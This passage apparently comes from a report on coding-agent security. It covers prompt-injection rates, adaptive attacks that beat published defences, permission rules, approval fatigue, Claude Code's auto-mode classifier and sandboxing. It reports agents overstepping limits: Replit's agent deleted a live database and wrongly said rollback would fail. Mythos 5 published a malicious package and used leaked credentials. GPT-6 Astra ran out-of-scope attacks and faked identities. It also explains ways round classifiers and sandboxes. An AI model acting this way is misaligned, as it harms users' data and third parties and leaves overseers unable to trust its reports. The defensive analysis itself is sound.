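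If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate, the probability over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Against Opus 5, where a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, an attacker would need about 500 attempts to reach the same probability. The lower rate matters if each attempt takes a person's time, but much less if a program can make the attempts automatically.

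Real attempts aren't independent. For a model with Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula predicts that an attacker would succeed within 10 attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks never worked in half the scenarios, the overall success rate couldn't exceed 50% after any number of attempts. Repeated attempts in one scenario also tend to fail for the same reason.

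Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, who can learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An attacker can therefore experiment in private until one text succeeds, then plant it on a page that thousands of agents will read. The expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If agents read injected text 10,000 times and it works 1% of the time, the expected number of compromised sessions is 100, although they may all come from the same few texts.

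### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that most tests of defences are too easy because they reuse a fixed list of old attacks. They took 12 published defences and attacked each one with methods tailored to it. The attackers included automated programs with a large computing budget and more than 500 people in an online competition. Some defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from the model.

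Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The results cover three of the methods described above:

- **Marked text:** The success rate against both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as little as 1% with standard attacks to over 95%.
- **Training on known attacks:** MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
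- **Input classifiers:** Attacks passed three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem, and many of the successful texts did not look harmful. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

These results undermine any claim of safety that depends on a fixed set of attacks, but they don't estimate the risk to an ordinary user. The automated attackers had ample computing power, and those facing the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. The test also used separate benchmarks for different defences, so readers can't use the percentages to rank them. It didn't measure the newest models, and the much lower rates in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggest that developers have made progress since.

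The paper also suggests an approach that developers can apply to language models. In image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed in much the same way, but training that kept searching for new attacks produced real robustness against the kinds of attack it used. This approach gives no assurance about kinds of attack that the search never tried.

### Limits written in a rules file

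Many teams also try to limit an agent with rules in a project file such as AGENTS.md, but these rules work only if the model follows them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length. It tested Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model), all with permission prompts off.

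Three of the agents were also tested for forbidden behaviour, but Gemini CLI was not, because Dhuri's prepaid credit ran out. The tests involved a service that refused a request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a recommendation to install an invented package. In the runs with the rules file and the runs with no file, a separate program called the gate blocked forbidden requests to the test service, except in the package test, which had no gate.

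The agents rarely tried to cross these limits. With the gate in place, they attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 runs that had the neutral file and no gate. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, made no forbidden request in any condition.

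Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but because of a script error, the runs with the rules file and those with no file all took place behind it. The study therefore can't show whether the rules change what an agent does at a boundary when nothing else stops it. One test hints that they might. OpenCode successfully used a found access token in all five runs without the file and in none with it, although the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs are too few to establish an effect, and Dhuri scored the study alone.

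An agent may recognise a suspicious instruction and still follow it. In one run with the neutral file, OpenCode noticed that the planted instruction presented sending a token as a harmless step. It sent the token anyway, because the request went to the local service it was already using, and mentioned the concern in its final message.

The rules also had an unintended effect on Codex, which applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program where the task didn't require it. As a result, its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Applying the rule this broadly was defensible, since the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reasonable interpretation. But the same sentence produced different behaviour in different agents, which is a serious weakness in anything meant to enforce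 a limit.

### Resistance as one layer among several

Model developers don't generally claim that training alone is enough. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. It also describes how Microsoft combines marked text, detection tools and FIDES, a system that uses fixed rules to control where information may flow. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model.

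The reply is sound, but the benefit of another layer depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two layers each let through 1% of attacks and their failures were independent, only 0.01% would pass both. A model and a classifier that read the same text can easily miss the same attacks. VentureBeat reports that added safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt on Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. It reports a proportionally smaller reduction, from 78.6% to 57.1%, for 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface.

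A layer that doesn't interpret the text blocks the same actions whatever the text says. If the shop's agent can contact only the package registry and the code host, a command that sends the token to an unknown address will fail even if the model follows the planted paragraph and runs it. The model's resistance still matters for the line in AGENTS.md, because the agent can write that line and push it without contacting any new address.

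## The case for checking each action before it runs

A planted paragraph does no harm until the agent acts on it. In the shop example, the token leaves the laptop only if the harness runs the seventh call, and the harness can pause for a decision before any call. Supporters of checking each action accept that models will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, so they put the protection at the authorisation stage, where a fixed rule, a person or a second model decides whether the proposed action may run.

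The same check also applies to mistakes, because it evaluates the action regardless of why the model proposed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes all of them to an overeager model.

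### Rules that the harness enforces

Fixed rules take the least computation of any check. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three types. An allow rule lets a tool call run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

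Docker's *Permissions* describes the same three types of rule but puts allow before ask, so a call that matches both would run without the prompt it would get in Claude Code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found safety controls ranging from essentially none to several layers.

A permission rule applies whether or not the model follows it, unlike a line in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Claude Code loads. A deny rule for the push command still applies if the model tries to push because of text an attacker planted.

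Rules for shell commands have a weakness because they match the text of the command. Claude Code splits a chained command and checks each part, so permission for the first part doesn't extend to the second. But you can usually start the same program in more than one way, and Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the usual form and isn't a security boundary around the program. Allow rules can also permit too much. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows anything a Python program can do.

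### What a person can judge

The person who set the task usually knows whether the developer wants to overwrite a branch today, which can't be determined from a rule written last month. She also knows which folder holds real invoices and which database is only a copy, and the model may have no way to find out. If she refuses a tool call, she can add a comment, which Claude Code passes to the model as the reason.

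People do reject proposals when they have something meaningful to judge. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan describes the whole job in words. Permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line.

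### Approval fatigue

The resulting 97% approval rate could come from careful users, so showing that people stop reading requires other evidence. If 99 of every 100 proposed commands are safe, an attentive user should approve 99% of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to a mode that approved everything. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

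In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure. A harness that treated such approvals as a preference and stopped prompting would be relying on choices users made while paying little attention.

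*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. Over the same period, approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. Some of the rise could be justified trust, but the drop in comments fits a loss of attention better. However, reviewing a finished change is a different job from answering a permission prompt.

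### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how closely people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it was harmless.

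Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, decides whether each command runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier also blocked all but 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused, along with 800 that a tester approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

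These numbers come from the company that sells the classifier, and the setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data of their own to lose. A developer might be more careful with a command aimed at her own production database. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't show how the classifier handles borderline cases. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

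Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may well have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which could produce a gap like this even if both checks were equally good.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

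### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path between frequent prompts and no checks. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions of Claude Code use it by default in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

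According to Anthropic's current documentation, each proposed action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. If the action matches one of the user's allow, ask or deny rules, that rule decides. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command.
2. Read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory go ahead without review, apart from edits to protected paths such as Claude Code's own settings folder.
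3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. It doesn't receive what the tools returned, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach it directly. CLAUDE.md is an exception because it comes from the project folder. If an attacker adds a line to that file, both the agent and the classifier will read it.

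Anthropic also removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input. An agent might justify deleting a branch by writing that the user had implicitly agreed to it, and the classifier could approve the deletion because of that claim. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well let the fewest dangerous actions through, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

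If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier lacks the context to distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out that context helps the classifier resist injection.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons through the case only if the first flags the action. If the action is refused, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it as the result of its tool call, and should then look for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

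During an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic said Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a long job, but gives a persistent agent more chances to find a version of the action that passes the check.

### Published error rates

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates with the March design. A miss is a dangerous action the classifier allowed, and a false alarm is a safe action it blocked.

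| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases. If those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't mention a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

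*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, also tested consent. It used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of these actions were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

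Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. They deliberately used prompts that were harder than ordinary requests, and they tested the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a two-week trial with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's invented attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A better classifier still can't catch problems in unreviewed edits, because it never receives them.

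In a later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result, since the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Harmful actions are rare, and this changes what an error rate means in practice. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. With *N* actions, a harmful share *h*, a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

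- expected misses = *N* × *h* × *m* = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- expected false alarms = *N* × (1 − *h*) × *f* = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

The classifier would block about 48 actions, of which about 8.3 would be harmful, so roughly five of every six blocks would be mistakes. With the first stage alone, expected misses would fall to 0.7, but false alarms would rise to about 849. If each false alarm produced a prompt, the user would again be clicking through prompts.

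Forty false alarms are tolerable mainly because auto mode returns them to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The 1.7 misses are harder to weigh because they could range from a deleted scratch file to a leaked production key.

The calculation assumes that the 52 overeager actions resemble the ten harmful ones here, and that other developers' safe actions resemble those of Anthropic's employees. The rate of one harmful action per thousand is invented. At ten per thousand, expected misses would rise to 17, false alarms would barely change, and about two-thirds of blocks would be correct. If the requests were as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' test, about eight of the original ten harmful actions would get through. These figures don't cover an attacker who keeps rewording an action until it passes.

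### How policy wording affects a classifier

A classifier's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 decision models and two general models on 2,643 invented tool calls, labelled against 28 rules such as one against permanently deleting data. Decision models are a new kind of model that returns a probability for each question and generates no text. Some harmless calls, such as a trial run of a deletion or a move to the trash, resembled harmful ones.

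Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight leading models found 85–90% of the hazards but interrupted 12–32% of the harmless actions. Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. The share of hazards found rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points for all 23 models still available, and false alarms fell for 21 of them. Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for his product, went from finding 89.3% of the hazards to finding 98.2%, and from interrupting 77 of the 252 harmless actions (30.6%) to interrupting 12 (4.8%).

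The reduction in interruptions depends on how rules combine. With the short definitions, Jev 1.14 gave a false alarm on only 2.49% of individual rule checks. But 23 rules applied to every action, and a false alarm on any one was enough to interrupt the action.

The strongest models did almost as well when general descriptions replaced the command names in the examples. Three of them also kept nearly all the gain when the same limits appeared as ordinary prose. Their gain apparently came from the information about each rule's limits, since they already knew what the commands do. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points without the names.

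Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells the policy engine that uses these rules. Other models wrote and labelled the data. The labels follow the fuller version of each rule, so some "misses" under the short definition may be reasonable readings of vague wording. The task is also narrower than auto mode's. Beno's headline figures measure whether a model recognises what an action does, while most of the misses Anthropic examined concerned whether the user had agreed to the action. Clearer rules help with the first problem but can't establish consent the user never expressed.

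### Harm that a single call doesn't show

Critics object that a check on one action can approve every step of a harmful task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. (The section on transactions returns to harm spread over several steps.)

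In a test of whether a better prompt helps, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original restriction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when it also stated the combined consequence. The difference between the last two rates is uncertain because the statistical interval includes the possibility of no effect. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the fullest prompt, about twice as long as with the conventional one. Nobody judged enough requests for fatigue to set in, so the results might not hold for people who answer hundreds of prompts.

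The other gap is that a command's text doesn't always show what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the same build command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with one that saw what each command had done in an isolated copy, the figure fell to 6.9%. Both classifiers ran on an OpenAI model and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash, so the experiment didn't test Anthropic's own service. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer who sees only text is missing the most useful evidence, which is the command's actual effects.

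Defenders of approval reply that it still catches gross errors with little overhead. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of its own agents from killing processes across roughly two thousand computing units and deleting training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. It stopped another from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. It was clear from the command and the request alone that both actions were wrong. The seventh call in the shop example is just as easy to judge, since fixing a rounding error never requires sending the shell's environment to an unknown address. The classifier can block that call without reading the page that prompted it.

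The faulty clean-up routine is harder to catch. The agent's edit to the rounding module skips the classifier because the file is inside the project. When the agent next runs the test, the classifier could detect the deletion, because its input includes earlier edits. But if the developer has an allow rule for her test command, the rule approves the run first, and nothing checks the code before it deletes the invoices. With or without that rule, the classifier can't check a library's code, because its input leaves out the contents of files that the agent only reads or runs.

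## The case for running generated code in confinement

Supporters of confinement run the agent's programs in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, processes and network addresses they can access. This limits the damage that a library can do when no classifier or developer has checked it. The limits apply whether the harm comes from a model's mistake, an outside attacker, or a model that takes harmful steps on its own while pursuing a task.

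### Accidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, which should have ruled out any change to live systems, but evidently nothing enforced it. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he recovered the data by hand.

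When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of what produced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and that Replit was introducing an automatic separation between development and production. His statement is more useful to a designer, because an agent with no connection to the production database can't delete its data, regardless of why it tries.

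Models sometimes write code that depends on a package that doesn't exist. This mistake becomes dangerous only if an attacker has published a package under that name. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on npm or on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Security researchers use the term slopsquatting for registering a name that models tend to invent and waiting for someone to install the package.

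In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues checked 576,000 code samples from 16 models for packages that did not exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models were invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. The rates were 3.6% to 5.0%, so the open model had caught up with the commercial ones, but the lowest rate had hardly improved. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

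Few attackers seem to have exploited invented package names so far. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names that Churilov tracked. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The study looked at single replies, whereas an agent can also run the install command. If the name doesn't exist, the command fails and the agent can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the command succeeds, and the package's code may run before the agent notices anything wrong.

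Checking that a package exists is not enough to prevent this. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for packages suggested by locally run coding models. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's count excludes packages that existed when the model named them, so it doesn't cover this mistake. A low-quality lookalike may be harmless, but a malicious one would also pass an existence check.

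### Code that arrives only at run time

In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack using a repository that contained no harmful code for a reviewer to find. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the README gave ordinary setup instructions. A Python package failed on first use and directed the user to run an initialisation command, which a coding agent such as Claude Code would run as routine error recovery. The command started a script that fetched the attacker's code from outside the repository, ran it, and gave the attacker a shell with the developer's privileges.

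The script fetched the code through DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. A firewall that inspects only web traffic could miss it.

0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute. That would help most with a script already on the disk. When the code comes from a server, the attacker can change it after someone inspects it and before it runs, unless the harness saves the inspected copy and runs that. 0DIN's demonstration shows that a repository's setup steps can be unsafe even when a review of the repository finds no problems. Because it is a proof of concept, it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against agents.

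### The model's own conduct

Problems can arise even when no outsider has planted anything malicious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it had to break into a practice network and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

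A document in the practice network had instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 registered that name on the real PyPI and published malicious code under it. The package stayed public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to scan them.

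The logs show those actions, but what the model "believed" is much harder to establish. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Yet when separate copies of the model saw the same tool outputs one at a time, they judged 79% to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times.

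Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Reruns of parts of the session suggest that the model's beliefs about its surroundings did affect its behavior. When the researchers stated outright that a host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route in every rerun, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

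In another experiment, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A closed network connection would not have become less effective after those turns. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

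Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) test of the model before its release. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install, against targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The whole test took place in a simulation, and AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

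AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The 29.2% is therefore a rate for one simulated security test, and it is weak evidence of how often Astra would attack anyone during a routine task such as fixing a rounding error. Anthropic likewise thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has asked them to carry out a cyberattack. But AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained,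 unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Limiting what a program can reach

Operators can decide what code from Mythos 5 or Astra is allowed to access without first settling whether either model meant harm. The code was connected to a production database in the Replit case, an attacker's server in the 0DIN case, and the public internet in the Mythos 5 case, and its job didn't require any of these connections.

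The argument for confinement is that nobody can tell from a program's text everything it will do, since its behaviour can depend on the date or on what a server sends back. Rice's theorem (1953) also rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program will ever do a particular thing, such as open a network connection. Listing what a program needs is much easier. The shop's invoice test needs the project's files and the Python libraries it loads. The operating system can block it from reaching anything else, whatever the reason for the attempt.

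In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. It explains that a harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but cannot see or control any other program that the call starts. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to start a restricted one. But a limit set in the operating system covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

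### What a sandbox shares with its host

The strength of a sandbox depends largely on how much it shares with its host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program makes a system call to the kernel whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel can get around any rule the kernel enforces.

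| Method | What the code shares with the host | What separates them | What an escape usually requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS | The kernel and the ordinary file system | Rules on which files and addresses a process may use | A gap in the rules, or a kernel flaw |
| System-call filtering | The kernel, with fewer ways to call it | A list of permitted calls | A flaw in a call that remains available |
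| Container | The kernel | The code's own view of files, processes and the network | A kernel flaw, or a loose setting |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, through a program called a hypervisor | A second kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor, or in something it shares |

A process sandbox is convenient on a laptop because it starts quickly and lets the agent work on the developer's real files. System-call filtering usually supplements another method. On Linux, for example, a standard filter can block the call that loads new code into the kernel, but it can't determine which file a program is trying to open, because it receives the memory address of the file's name and can't read the name.

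A container gives a program its own set of files and a list of processes that leaves out the host's. To the program, the container looks like a separate computer, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel gives an attacker control of the virtual machine and leaves the host's kernel untouched. Full virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than containers. MicroVMs reduce both by leaving out most of the simulated hardware, and Kata Containers puts each container, or a small group of them, inside a light virtual machine.

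This ranking assumes a sensible setup. A virtual machine with the developer's whole home folder attached for reading and writing does nothing to protect that folder. A strict process sandbox would protect it better, even though it shares the host's kernel.

### Limits on files and network addresses

Someone still has to choose the limits for any of these sandboxes. File rules normally treat reading and writing separately. A test may need to read Python's libraries but has no reason to change them, so the rules can allow reads and block writes. Deleting a file counts as a write, so the same block protects the libraries from a faulty clean-up routine.

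Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. The safest starting point is to refuse every connection and then allow the few that the job needs. NVIDIA suggests enforcing a narrow list through a proxy or by network address and port. It also recommends limiting DNS to trusted servers, because a lookup can carry data out even when the program never opens an ordinary connection. A stolen secret could form part of the name that the program asks about. (A later section covers what network limits cost in completed tasks.)

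Even a strictly enforced address list can let a program send data to an attacker. Code hosts and package registries are open to the public, so an attacker can have an account on a site that the developer's agent must use. If the proxy checks only the site's name, the program can send data to that account.

### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more. Several concern hooks, commands that a harness runs automatically at a set event, such as the user submitting a prompt.

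| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known, trusted addresses | Required | Keeps code from sending data out or giving an attacker a remote shell |
| Block writes outside the project's workspace | Required | Some files elsewhere run automatically or redirect traffic, so changing them can let code persist or leave the sandbox |
| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Required | They can define hooks and start-up commands, which often run outside the sandbox, and they shape later sessions |
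| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder for code to explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, as a separate user where possible | Recommended | Covers hooks, skills and MCP start-up scripts as well as the agent's shell |
| Use virtualisation to give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limits what a kernel flaw exposes |
| Ask for approval each time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | One approval could otherwise cover later requests that nobody has seen |
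| Supply secrets separately, so that the agent doesn't receive them | Recommended | Code can't leak a secret that isn't there (the next section explains how) |
| Limit how long each sandbox lasts | Recommended | Code, secrets and company data would otherwise build up in it |

An AISI experiment in April 2026 gives some support to the advice about exploring the machine. AISI ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and took initial measures to hide where it was running. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of one operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

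The guidance keeps human approval but tries to make it rare. A company first lists sensitive files that stay blocked even if a user clicks "approve". Inside the workspace, the agent can read and write freely, except for configuration files. The company can also permit specific exceptions, such as reading the one key the code host requires. Anything else fails unless the user approves that single case. Prompts then appear mainly when something unusual has happened, so a user has more reason to read them than to read the hundredth request to run a test.

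NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule for configuration files. Agents should not be able to change them even with the user's approval, so users have to make any edits themselves. In the red team's Codex test, an operating-system block on writes to these files would have stopped the malicious library from writing its AGENTS.md file, although the library could still have altered the source code directly.

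### The failing test in a sandbox

Suppose the shop's developer runs her harness in a virtual machine that contains a copy of the project and nothing else of hers. The machine's network rules allow connections to the model provider, the package registry, the code host and the site with the library's documentation. She starts the harness from a clean shell, so the deployment token isn't in its environment.

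Calls 1 and 5 run the invoice test. The project's libraries can read and change the copied files, but her other projects, her browser data and the real invoices elsewhere on her laptop aren't in the confined environment. The faulty clean-up routine can delete only files in the copy. If she had attached her real project folder, the routine would delete her original files, and she would need a snapshot to restore them.

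The network rules stop the seventh call from reaching the unknown address. They would also stop a library that tried to reach it during the test, when there is no separate tool call for a person or classifier to review.

Call 6 is the hardest to confine because it is meant to have an effect outside the sandbox. The agent must be able to contact the code host and push a branch. That branch would include any backdoor in the rounding module, and any line planted in AGENTS.md if nothing protects that file. Her colleagues may then run the code on laptops with no sandbox.

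### Trusted programs that read the agent's files

The same thing can happen on a single machine, and this is the main objection to how coding agents use sandboxes. In July 2026, researchers reported escapes from the sandboxes of several leading agents. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the problem as host components reading what the agent has written.

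In such an escape, the sandboxed code only has to write a file in the project folder, which it is allowed to do. Later, a program outside the sandbox, such as the developer's editor, opens the file and carries out a command or setting in it with the developer's full privileges. Hardy's compiler likewise used its own authority on a name that someone else supplied. A stronger kernel boundary would not prevent this, because the designer deliberately lets sandboxed code write to the project folder.

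Supporters of confinement reply that the boundary was in the wrong place. They would protect the files that outside programs act on and bring those programs inside the boundary. NVIDIA's controls do both by blocking changes to configuration files and confining the editor with every process it starts.

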